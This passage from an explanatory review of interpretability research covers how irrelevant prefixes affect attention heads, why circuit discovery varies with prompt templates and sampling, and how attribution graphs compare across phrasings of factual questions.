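Here g is the correct answer and a_h is the share of the head's attention from the last position that goes to the prefix. If 40% of a head's attention goes to the prefix and its attribution to "Berlin" falls from 1.2 to 0.7, that prompt contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A head whose attribution rises gets zero. The heads with the highest scores are the intrusion heads.

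The researchers ranked the attention heads on one set of questions and studied them on another. In four of the five models, between 14 and 19 of the top 20 heads were in the last third of the network. The ranking measure may exaggerate this pattern. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that, in one model, direct attribution gave the later half of the layers about twice as much credit as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components from either half changed a similar share of predictions (32% and 29%).

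A head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, so Kukreja and colleagues could separate the prefix's contribution from that of the other positions. The prefix accounted for between 32% and 94% of the heads' extra support for words such as "Computers", but almost none of the lost support for the answer. In Pythia, that loss came from smaller contributions from the question's subject (0.28), its relation (0.23) and the final position (0.15). Support for "Berlin" therefore fell because the heads passed on less from the question, not because "Computers" directly suppressed it.

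None of Llama's top twenty intrusion heads is among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues identified for capital cities. This is weak evidence that the groups are distinct, because two random sets of those sizes would share no heads about half the time. Their positions are more informative, since seventeen of the twenty intrusion heads are in the last third of the network, compared with three of the 36 entrainment heads.

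### Undoing the damage

Attribution only suggests which parts of a model might matter, so Kukreja and colleagues also intervened on the models. One plausible cause was a group of middle-layer attention heads that pick out the answer when a helpful prefix contains it. These heads put 19% to 27% of their attention on the correct answer in such prompts, but only about 1% on unrelated filler. Irrelevant prefixes still changed the middle layers' output.

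To measure how much this mattered, Kukreja and colleagues used activation patching. In the run with the irrelevant prefix, they replaced the last-position output of every attention head in the middle third of the network with the same head's output from a run without the prefix. This restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit in four models. It failed in Qwen, where the estimate for long prefixes was −6% and short prefixes had not lowered the logit.

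Inserting outputs from a run without a prefix should undo the prefix's good effects as well as its bad ones, and it removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of helpful prefixes in the same four models and 33% in Qwen. The experiment shows that a prefix's influence passes through these layers, but it doesn't provide a way to block only the harm. Preventing the same heads from attending to the prefix raised the answer's logit by at most 0.17. Most of the influence presumably reaches the heads indirectly, through other positions or earlier layers that the prefix has already altered.

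A more drastic intervention replaces the whole residual stream at the last position with the stream from a clean prompt, at every step of the reply. Kukreja and colleagues tried this on two sets of math problems, questions about Wikipedia passages, and biomedical questions, all with irrelevant material added. It recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. In Llama, the replacement happens at layer 30 of 32, when the model has almost finished choosing the next token, so a figure near 100% is unsurprising and gives little evidence about where the damage arises.

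Masking is more practical because it needs no clean run. Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten intrusion heads per model from attending to the context, leaving out heads that help retrieve answers from it. The blocked attention shifts to the rest of the prompt, which strengthens what the heads take from the question. This mask recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks, compared with 31% for a mask of twenty heads that included some of the retrieval heads. For the biomedical questions, the paper reports 63% in the main results and 45% in an appendix. The lower figure would reduce the 57% average to 52%.

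The ten-head mask helped surprisingly little on the factual questions used to identify the heads. In Llama, short prefixes lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.45 on average, and the mask raised it by 0.009. Yet with eight irrelevant passages in the prompt, the mask raised Llama's accuracy on the Wikipedia questions from 18% to 47%. The heads may do something in long prompts that the experiments on single facts did not capture. Masking ten random heads on the same tasks would show how much of the recovery depends on masking these particular heads.

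With a helpful prefix alone, masking a related set of twenty heads lowered the log probability of the answer by at most 0.024. But when the prompt contained both an irrelevant and a helpful prefix, masking all of the context made the answer less probable in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Avoiding this drop requires knowing in advance which part of the context is irrelevant.

### Compared with what?

The loss caused by a prefix is a difference between two runs, so it depends on which run is the reference. Comparing with the bare question holds the question, the model and the scored answer fixed. But adding "Computers are useful" changes several things at once. The prompt gets longer, the question moves to later positions, the attention heads have more tokens to attend to, and the new tokens have a meaning. Any of these could lower the logit of "Berlin".

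Kukreja and colleagues therefore also compared irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same number of tokens, so that length and position were fixed too and only the content differed. They then added vocabulary controls, words that match the word of interest in frequency and in the size of its vector u_t. A change of context might raise or lower all words of a certain kind, and subtracting the change in the matched words removes this shift.

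The measured effect of the sentence depends on the baseline. Suppose a group of heads gives "Berlin" an attribution of 3.0 with no prefix, 2.5 after filler and 2.4 after "Computers are useful". The attribution after the sentence is 0.6 lower than with no prefix, but only 0.1 lower than after filler. If the attributions of the matched words are also 0.1 lower after the sentence than after filler, that remaining drop is not specific to "Berlin".

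The real attributions followed a similar pattern:

| Compared with | What it holds fixed | Support for words in the prefix | Support for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Question, model, scored answer | Rises | Falls |
| Filler of equal length | Also length and position | Rises | Much of the fall disappears, though some remains for long prefixes in Qwen and GPT-2 XL |
| Filler, after subtracting matched words | Also general shifts in similar words | Rises by 0.14 to 0.29 | Rises by 0.01 to 0.22 in four models, falls by 0.01 in GPT-2 XL |

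The last row covers the top twenty intrusion heads, while the other two cover a set without the main retrieval heads, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Still, the extra support for "Computers" appears in every comparison, while most of the lost support for "Berlin" disappears in at least one. Much of that loss seems to come from having any text before the question. The intrusion score uses the bare question as its reference, so it may partly select heads that respond to any prefix, whatever its topic. Recomputing the score with filler as the reference would test this.

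Kukreja and colleagues ran a more direct test of the effect on the final answer than these attributions provide. They kept the irrelevant prefix but replaced what the intrusion heads could read from it with the corresponding values from filler. The correct answer became more probable in Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL, after both short and long prefixes. So in those three models, the content of the irrelevant text does some harm beyond the effect of its length.

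Filler can have effects of its own, as a dispute about long prompts shows. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) concludes that a prompt's length lowers performance even without distraction. Part of its evidence comes from hiding the added tokens from the model's attention while keeping their positions. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, applied the same procedure to a task in which a small Qwen model had to find a four-digit code in a 32,000-token prompt. Accuracy was 48% to 54% with the filler hidden and 96% to 99% with it visible. Hiding the tokens leaves long gaps between positions, which the model was not trained on, so the procedure measures more than the effect of length.

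Visible filler can also lower accuracy. On multiple-choice exam questions, Liu found that about 4,000 tokens of ordinary neutral text lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while a similar amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. A researcher who used blank space as the neutral baseline could conclude that an irrelevant paragraph had improved the model's answers.

### When irrelevant text belongs in the explanation

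Many of the misleading highlights in the previous section marked words that were poor evidence of where an answer came from. The sentence about computers, however, changes the model's computation, so any explanation of why the model gave "Berlin" less support has to include it. An explanation that left it out, or averaged away its effect over many prompts, would describe how the model answers the bare question rather than the prompt it received.

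The reference condition determines how specific the explanation can be. The study supports saying that the word "Computers" raised its own logit. It is usually safer to attribute the lost support for "Berlin" to the presence of some text before the question, unless a comparison with filler shows that the text's content mattered. Researchers who compare attribution graphs also choose a reference condition when they pick a neutral query as a baseline.

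## Circuits that change when a task is reworded

Circuit discovery, the search for the components and connections that perform a task, also depends on a reference condition. Researchers compare each prompt with an altered version, and the resulting circuit explains only the difference between the two. The prompts usually come from a few templates, sentence patterns whose slots the researcher fills with different words. If rewording the task changes the circuit, the circuit may describe the templates rather than the task. Two studies from June 2026 seem to disagree about this. In one, GPT-2 Small used almost entirely different connections for the same grammatical task when the sentence pattern changed. In the other, circuits that differed in many of their connections could replace each other with little loss.

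### How researchers find a circuit

A common test case is subject-verb agreement, the choice of a singular or plural verb to match the subject. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, pair each clean prompt, such as "The book on the table", with a corrupted prompt that calls for the other verb form, such as "The books on the table". They measure the behavior with M, the probability of the verb forms that fit the clean prompt minus the probability of the competing forms. If M is 0.6 on the clean prompt and −0.4 on the corrupted one, the circuit has to account for a change of 1.0.

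The researchers then treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, and an edge joins two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has about 30,000 such edges. The researchers score each edge by how much M would change if that edge alone carried its activation from the corrupted prompt. Most methods estimate this change from gradients. They average each edge's scores over many prompt pairs and keep a chosen number of edges with the largest absolute averages. They then prune any edge that isn't on a path from the model's input to its output, and the remaining graph is the circuit.

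To check the circuit, they run the model on the clean prompt while holding every edge outside the circuit at its corrupted value. Faithfulness is the share of the original change that survives:

faithfulness = [M_circuit(clean) − M(corrupted)] / [M_model(clean) − M(corrupted)]

If the circuit alone brings M from −0.4 up to 0.5, its faithfulness is 0.9 / 1.0 = 0.9. Wu and colleagues report unfaithfulness, |1 − faithfulness|, which is 0.1 here. A faithful circuit can produce most of the change by itself, but another set of edges might do equally well.

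### What the corrupted prompt leaves out

As with any activation patching, the explanation omits whatever the two prompts share. Both "The book on the table" and "The books on the table" can continue with a verb, so edges that lead the model to predict a verb should score near zero, even if the model relies on them heavily. The circuit explains why the verb is singular or plural, but not why the model predicts a verb. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, Wu and colleagues corrupt the prompt by replacing the second "John" with a third name. A person's name fits next in both versions, so the circuit should cover only the choice between Mary and John.

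The clean and corrupted prompts in a pair also share a template, so the template's direct effect on the output cancels. But the template can still determine which edges carry information about number. In the prompt "The teachers the parent", the verb has to agree with "parent", the last word, so the information is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", attention heads have to bring it from earlier in the sentence. Comparing clean and corrupted prompts cannot remove this difference between templates, because both prompts in a pair have the same structure.

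The circuit can also depend on how the prompts are corrupted. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, and found that the circuit in GPT-2 Small changed with the amount of noise.

### Variation from the sample of prompts

A circuit can change even when new prompts are drawn from the same templates. Wu and colleagues call this resampling variance. Méloux and colleagues traced it to the edge scores. When they measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a gradient-based estimate, it often exceeded the mean.

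Wu and colleagues argue that integrated gradients, the averaging method from the section on saliency, adds to this noise when researchers apply it to edges. It multiplies the total change in an edge's activation, from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, by the average gradient. Conductance, the score they propose instead, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step:

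conductance: Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

where gₖ is the gradient and aₖ the edge's activation at step k. The example below, adapted from their proof, has three steps.

| | Rise in activation at each step | Gradient at each step | Conductance | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 5 × ⅔ ≈ 3.3 |
| Edge B | 3, 3, 3 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 9 × ⅓ = 3 |

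Edge A's activation rises most during the step when the output does not respond to it. Integrated gradients still credits A for that rise and ranks it first, although edge B changes the output more. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance ranks edges by their true effects when those effects add up. Effects in a real network interact, so the proof only partly guarantees a correct ranking.

Both studies compare circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges with 60 in common score 60/140, or 0.43, even though each shares 60% of its edges with the other. A difference in size also limits the score. A circuit of 50 edges that lies entirely inside a circuit of 100 scores only 0.5.

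Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the resulting circuits. Circuits based on conductance overlapped across the sets at least as much as those based on integrated gradients, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

### Variation between individual prompts

A circuit that is faithful on average can score very badly on a single prompt. For one sentence, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 as the circuit grew. Wu and colleagues attribute most such extremes to division by a very small number and consider them largely harmless. For example, suppose the full model changes M by 0.50 on one sentence and the circuit changes it by 0.45, while on another sentence the changes are 0.01 and 0.03. Unfaithfulness is 0.1 for the first sentence and 2 for the second, even though the circuit's absolute error is smaller on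 the second.

A subtler cause is that when a sentence has a weak effect on M, the scores are spread more evenly over the edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total.

Wu and colleagues recommend summing the changes over all sentences before dividing. In the example, the circuit's total is 0.48 and the model's is 0.51, which gives an unfaithfulness of about 0.06 instead of an average of 1.05. Summing first prevents a few tiny denominators from dominating the result, but it allows a shortfall on one sentence to cancel an excess on another. It also gives the most weight to sentences with strong effects, so a circuit could fail on a template to which the model responds weakly and still have a good overall score.

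### Two groups of sentences with almost no shared edges

Rewording had a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 agreement prompts from different templates, found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 Small, and compared every pair of circuits. They chose a circuit size that brought average unfaithfulness below 0.2. The circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap inside each group and almost none between them. Because different prompts in the same group produced such similar circuits, the lack of overlap between groups can't be explained by a method too noisy to find the same edges twice.

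The position of the deciding noun could explain some of this split. About half of the templates end with that noun, as in "The teachers the parent," and the others place it earlier. Comparing circuits between these two sets would show whether the split depends on the noun's position or on some other feature of the sentence.

Méloux and colleagues found a smaller effect of rewording. Across their models and tasks, circuits from paraphrased prompts had an average overlap of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for circuits from random resamples of the original prompts. But they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the average excludes the task with the largest split in GPT-2 Small. Each of their circuits also combines many prompts, which could hide differences between templates.

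In one example, Wu and colleagues replace the circuit from one sentence with the circuit from another. They found one circuit on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and the other on "The teachers the parent". The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share about 164, for an overlap of 0.126. That is low, though two random circuits of those sizes would share fewer than 20 edges.

| Edges that carry clean activations | M for "The senators like to watch television shows and" | M for "The teachers the parent" |
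|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The sentence's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other sentence's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

With the borrowed circuit, the model favored the wrong verb form for "The teachers the parent". Wu and colleagues conclude that the circuit pushed the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. But the direction depends on where M started, which is its value for the corrupted prompt, and their table omits that value for this case. If M started at −0.3, the borrowed circuit moved it slightly in the right direction, but not far enough. Either result would mean that the first circuit is unreliable for controlling the model's grammar in general, but only a push in the wrong direction would mean that the circuit works backward.

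### Sparse training does not merge the circuits

A model with fewer connections might have to use the same ones for every template. Wu and colleagues tested this idea on sparse models, which other researchers had trained on computer code with most of the weights forced to zero. These models have smaller circuits than dense models. The two tasks were to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it and to continue correctly after the Python keywords "else" or "elif". All circuits contained about 5.2% of the model's edges.

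On the quotation task, circuits for different templates overlapped at 0.37 in a dense model and 0.31 in the sparse model closest to it in quality. On the other task, the overlap was 0.39 in both models. As the number of nonzero weights in the sparse models fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on the quotation task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the other. But the overlap between circuits for the two different tasks also rose, by about as much as the overlap between templates of the quotation task. The models may have reused their few remaining connections for everything, without developing a common mechanism for each task.

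### When only the words change

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the structure of the prompt fixed and varied only how common its words were. In their main task, a copying task, each prompt contained five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the sixth. The corrupted prompt had random words in place of the repeated five. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the model's training data. A fifth condition drew on all four bands. Because rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalized, the researchers used only lowercase words and matched their lengths across bands.

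For each condition, the researchers generated three separate sets of prompts and extracted a circuit from each. Doing this in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits. They then tested each circuit on prompts from the other conditions.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
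| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped at 0.366, only slightly less than the 0.385 for two circuits from the same band. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't show that the model processes rare and common words differently. Frequency did have a statistically reliable effect on which edges the search selected, but the effect was tiny compared with the variation between repeated searches. It also made little difference to accuracy.

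Redundancy in the model probably explains how such different circuits can work equally well. The search method, ACDC, removes an edge whenever doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. If two edges carry the same information, removing either one changes little, so the search can drop one and must then keep the other. Small differences between prompts may determine which edge it keeps. Erasure had the same problem when two passages both stated the answer.

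Redundancy also affects the search for a shared core. If two edges are interchangeable and the search chooses one in some conditions and the other elsewhere, keeping only the edges found in every condition discards both. Edges that appeared in all five conditions retained 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Including every edge that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four models above 70 million parameters.

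Another of the study's tests is harder to interpret. The researchers added each band's own edges to the strict core. Depending on the model, this improved accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the edges' own band. But in every model, the reported improvement on a circuit's own band matches the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and the study also finds that edges unique to one condition do almost nothing to close that gap. The added edges therefore probably included some that other bands also used, which would make their transfer less surprising. The whole-circuit tests in the table do not have this problem.

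Circuits did not always transfer equally well in both directions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits had more edges and included many of those in the common-word circuits. That is compatible with a single mechanism, but the common-word circuits cannot fully replace the rare-word circuits when they are this much less accurate on rare words.

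The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the last position with the stream from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. But the swap worked best late in the network (at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for example), so, like the late swap that Kukreja and colleagues made in Llama, it reveals little about how the model found the answer.

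### Checking that the tests can find a real difference

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the method could detect separate mechanisms, because broad transfer would mean little if it couldn't. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules.

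Before looking for circuits, the researchers disabled parts of these models to check that the models used separate components for each rule. In six models, disabling attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not memory, and disabling the multilayer perceptrons did the reverse. In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped at 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly to new prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped at 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. A circuit tested on the other rule favored that rule's answer over the competing rule's answer only 57.7% of the time, close to chance.

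So the method can detect two mechanisms that use different types of component. It might miss subtler differences, such as two ways of using the same attention heads. Both parts of the study also treat each edge as a single unit across all token positions, so the circuits cannot distinguish mechanisms that use the same edges at different positions in the prompt.

### How coarse evaluation makes circuits look better

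The results of transfer tests also depend on which edges the researcher preserves when running a circuit. Suppose an attention head has edges to 50 later components, and only two of those edges are in the circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps those two and holds the other 48 at their corrupted values. Source-level evaluation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues describe as the more common practice, keeps all 50 because the head has at least one edge in the circuit.

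They applied both tests to the strict core, the edges common to all five conditions. Source-level accuracy was higher than edge-level accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where it was 97% compared with about 12%. The strict core is deliberately incomplete, however. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B already had an edge-level accuracy of 88%, so they could gain at most 12 points. But the error matters most when researchers compare conditions, because an incomplete circuit with all its extra edges restored may appear to work in every condition.

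### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies agree where their experiments are most alike. Wu and colleagues found that circuits for prompts with the same template are usually very similar, even when the words differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their experiment on subject-verb agreement, using one short sentence pattern and nouns grouped into frequency bands. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits extracted repeatedly from the same band, and each circuit was at most 1.9 percentage points more accurate on its own band than on the others. Changing the words within a sentence pattern therefore seems to leave the mechanism for subject-verb agreement mostly intact.

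The papers differ over what a low overlap between circuits means. Wu and colleagues infer that models use redundant algorithms for different templates, and suggest that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. An overlap near zero is stronger evidence of redundant algorithms than the 0.37 in Pythia-1.4B, but it is still not conclusive. Méloux and colleagues ran one search with different settings on a task about comparing years. Two of the resulting circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared only three, yet their outputs differed from the full model's on about the same proportion of prompts (20% and 19%). The prompts were the same, so the difference between the circuits came entirely from the search settings.

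To show that a model uses different mechanisms for two templates, researchers must test each template's circuit on the other template. Wu and colleagues report one such test, with the sentences about the senators and the teachers. The broader test by Rai and colleagues, in which most pairs of task variants failed to transfer both ways, is better evidence that rewording can change how a model performs a task. Some changes in the prompt's form seem harmless, though. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten distracting words from the copying task, the new circuits in Pythia-160M had an overlap of only 0.539 with the originals, but each circuit's accuracy on the other version of the task was within four points of its accuracy on its own. The circuit from the shorter prompts was less accurate on both versions, so it was worse overall rather than specialized for short prompts.

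Comparing circuits by overlap can also miss real differences, because one component can do its job in different ways. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces the signals each attention head responds to in a single run, without a corrupted prompt. GPT-2 Small uses the same head to copy the right name in "Justin and Daniel ... Daniel gave a snack to" and "Jack and Kelly ... Jack gave a basketball to". In the second sentence, where the answer is the later name, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. In the first, the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive, but the signals also differ numerically. Comparing only the heads would miss this difference, and comparing edges might too. Graphs of the features inside components show individual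 prompts in more detail.

### What an average over templates describes

Most researchers mix templates, hoping that averaging will remove what is specific to each one. The hypothetical scores below show why the result depends on the mix.

| Edge | Template A | Template B | Average, half A | Average, 80% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
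| 4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

With equal numbers of prompts from each template, a circuit of one edge would contain only edge 3, which both templates use. A circuit of three edges would also include edges 1 and 2, blending two mechanisms that never operate together. Edge 4 matters for both templates, but this circuit would leave it out because its effects on the two cancel. If 80% of the prompts used template A, the three edges would be 1, 3 and 4, which is the circuit for A alone. That circuit might still look faithful over the whole dataset.

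Researchers cannot easily predict which templates are safe to combine. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* clustered the circuits that two models of similar size used on the same set of name sentences. GPT-2 Small's circuits formed one cluster for each order of the names, with no clear effect of other wording, while Pythia-160M's circuits formed more numerous, smaller clusters that followed the wording. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits clustered first by name order and then by language (English, Spanish, French or Portuguese). A dataset balanced for name order would therefore mix two clusters in GPT-2 Small, and a dataset with a fixed order but varied wording would mix several in Pythia-160M.

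Sun avoids choosing a cutoff by keeping every edge's score and comparing the rankings, a measure Sun calls circuit stability. Sun also relates changes in circuits to changes in behavior. Gemma-2-2b's circuits for addition differed depending on whether the longer number came first or second, although the order does not affect the sum. For some combinations of lengths, reversing the order also changed accuracy by more than 20%. In phi-1.5, another small model, adding parentheses to logical expressions whose only operator was "not" changed the circuits and reduced accuracy by 40%, although the answers stayed the same.

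Differences in accuracy make it more plausible that the model really handles the two forms differently, but they don't prove it. One mechanism can work better on some inputs than on others, and Sun acknowledges that different circuits may implement the same algorithm. Stable accuracy doesn't prove that the two forms share a mechanism either, since the small models in the positive control had nearly perfect accuracy on both rules while using separate components for each.

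A better test would extend Bayat Makou and colleagues' design to sentence structure. Researchers would extract several circuits from each template, using new words each time, and run every circuit on every template at the level of edges. The repeated extractions would show how much overlap and accuracy vary when the template stays the same. If circuits worked about as well on other templates as on new prompts from their own, the edges that most templates share could reasonably describe a common mechanism. If circuits worked across templates in the same group but not on templates in other groups, each group would need its own circuit.

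## Attribution graphs compared across phrasings of one question

An attribution graph describes a model's computation in more detail than a circuit of attention heads and perceptrons. It shows how the tokens of one prompt influence one output through internal features, which are patterns of activity that ideally correspond to recognizable concepts, such as Texas. Because each graph covers a single prompt, it contains features for that prompt's wording as well as features for the operation the researcher wants to study. Researchers try to tell the two kinds apart by comparing graphs across several prompts.

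### Building a graph

Individual neurons can be hard to interpret, so researchers train a transcoder, a separate network that imitates a multilayer perceptron using features that are mostly inactive on any given token. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, write the approximation as

MLP(x) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ · dᵢ + b

where fᵢ is how strongly feature i fires, dᵢ is the vector it adds to the residual stream, and b is a constant. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also write to all later layers. Putting the transcoder in place of the perceptrons gives a replacement model. Researchers also freeze the attention weights at their values for the prompt, so that each feature's direct effect on later features is linear.

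*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) describes the resulting graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the output logits, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by the effect of one unit of that activation on the target. If a feature fires at 3 and each unit raises the target's input by 0.5, the weight is 1.5.

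A node's influence is the share of the output it accounts for, summed over all paths from the node to the output. (This is different from the influence score of a training example.) Suppose the logit for "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a Texas feature, 30% from a feature for capitals and 10% directly from a Dallas feature. If the Texas feature gets 80% of its input from the Dallas feature, the Dallas feature's influence is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58.

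A short factual prompt can produce a graph with thousands of features. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, keep only the most influential features that together account for 95% of the total influence, typically 200 to 700. Researchers then group features with similar roles into supernodes. Doing this by hand can take an expert about two hours per prompt.

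### Features for the words and features for the task

Birardi and Paulo automated the grouping. For each question, a language model writes four or five short sentences about the same concepts. Birardi and Paulo call these sentences probe prompts, although no trained probe is involved. Fixed rules then sort the features by the tokens they respond to. For example, a feature that peaks on "Texas" wherever the word occurs is classified as a Texas detector.

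A label based on a single prompt would often be wrong. In the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature in Gemma-2-2B fired only on "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. In the other sentences it also fired on "as" and "the", most strongly on the "the" before "capital city". Birardi and Paulo concluded that it promotes the word "capital". That label is only approximate, because the feature also fired on "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin", where the next word is the name of a capital.

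The method sorted 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight groups. Five are specific to this question: Dallas, Texas, Austin, and two groups of features that promote the words "Texas" and "Austin". The other three would fit the same question about any other city: capital, state, and the features that promote "capital". About half of the influence from the prompt to the output passed through the grouped features, so the groups leave much of the computation unexplained.

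To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed features from one city's graph and amplified the matching features from another's, trying to make the model name the other state's capital. At a fixed strength, this worked for 43.6% of 2,450 pairs when they changed the state and capital features. Also changing the city features lowered the success rate to 31.5%, and changing the city features alone gave 8.3%. In questions about who wrote a book, also changing the features for the character named in the question cut the success rate from 66.7% to 5.6%. Some of the drop may occur because changing more features at the same strength disturbs the model more. Still, the features for the words in the question were clearly poor targets for changing the answer.

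### How much the graphs share

Birardi and Paulo also tested whether an entity's features stay the same when the prompt changes. For each of 97 entities, such as cities and paintings, they wrote five phrasings that call for the same answer and built a graph for each phrasing. The table shows the average overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, for the whole graph and for three ranges of layers.

| Subject of the questions | Pairs compared | Whole graph | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
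|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 1,225 | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.440 | 0.293 |
| Authors of books | 210 | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.340 | 0.184 |
| Founders of companies | 91 | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.308 | 0.164 |
| Painters | 66 | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.212 |

Each pair behind these figures compares questions about two different entities, although the paper presents the figures as overlap across phrasings. There are exactly 1,225 ways to pair 50 states, and the other counts also match the number of possible pairs. The 0.465 therefore measures overlap between questions about different states, and does not show how much of the Dallas graph would stay the same if the question were reworded.

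In the same experiment, features' activation patterns were consistent across phrasings, with a stability above 0.90 in all four domains, and features peaked on the same token 85% to 98% of the time. But how features fire only partly determines a graph, because a feature can fire the same way on two phrasings and influence the output in only one of them.

The overlap was 1.4 to 3 times as high in early layers as in late ones. Birardi and Paulo conclude that early layers contain structure that the model reuses for every entity, while late layers contain features specific to each entity. The late features presumably differ because the answers do. But the early overlap could also come from shared wording. All the questions about state capitals use words like "capital" and "state", and early features often detect particular words, so the graphs would share many features even if the model used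 a different method to find each answer.

Some features that appear in two graphs are labeled differently in each. The graphs for Dallas and for Oakland, California, had 148 grouped features in common, and 29 of these fell into different groups. Fifteen of the 29 were labeled as promoting "Austin" in one graph and "Sacramento" in the other. A researcher with only the Dallas graph would have named these 15 features after Austin, although they seem to help produce whichever capital is the answer.

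A crossed design would separate the effects of wording and entity. Researchers would compare graphs for the same city in different phrasings, and graphs for different cities in the same phrasing. If the graphs overlapped much more in the first comparison than in the second, they would depend more on the city than on the wording.

### Adding one word to the question

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, made a smaller change, adding one word to the end of a question while keeping the entity fixed. The word was polite, random (such as "banana") or hostile at one of three increasing levels. The questions came from the standard tests ARC-Easy (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic) and MMLU (academic subjects). They built graphs for three small models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B.

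For each question, they measured how much every feature's activation varied with the added word. They called the quarter of nodes that varied least core nodes, and the quarter that varied most variant nodes. On ARC-Easy, the averages were:

| Added word | Core activation | Variant activation | Core influence | Variant influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.051 | 3.40 | 0.86 |
| Polite | 0.168 | 0.106 | 2.48 | 1.00 |
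| Random | 0.190 | 0.130 | 2.52 | 1.32 |
| Mildly hostile | 0.191 | 0.109 | 2.69 | 1.04 |
| Insulting | 0.162 | 0.125 | 2.06 | 1.09 |
| Profane | 0.172 | 0.134 | 2.58 | 1.46 |

Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the added words shift computation from stable reasoning to wording-sensitive features. Part of this pattern follows from how they chose the nodes. A feature for bananas is inactive until someone adds "banana", so it will tend to count as a variant node, and its activation can only rise. In examples from each test, the most active features mostly matched the added word. In Gemma, the same banana feature ranked first for questions about forest fires, running speed and days of the week.

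Influence is a fairer measure because the researchers did not use it to select the nodes. Averaged over the three tests, activation changed by 41% in core nodes, 122% in randomly chosen nodes and 202% in variant nodes. Influence changed by 40%, 45% and 49%, respectively. On MMLU, it changed less in variant nodes than in core nodes. The selection therefore probably accounts for much of the large gap in activation.

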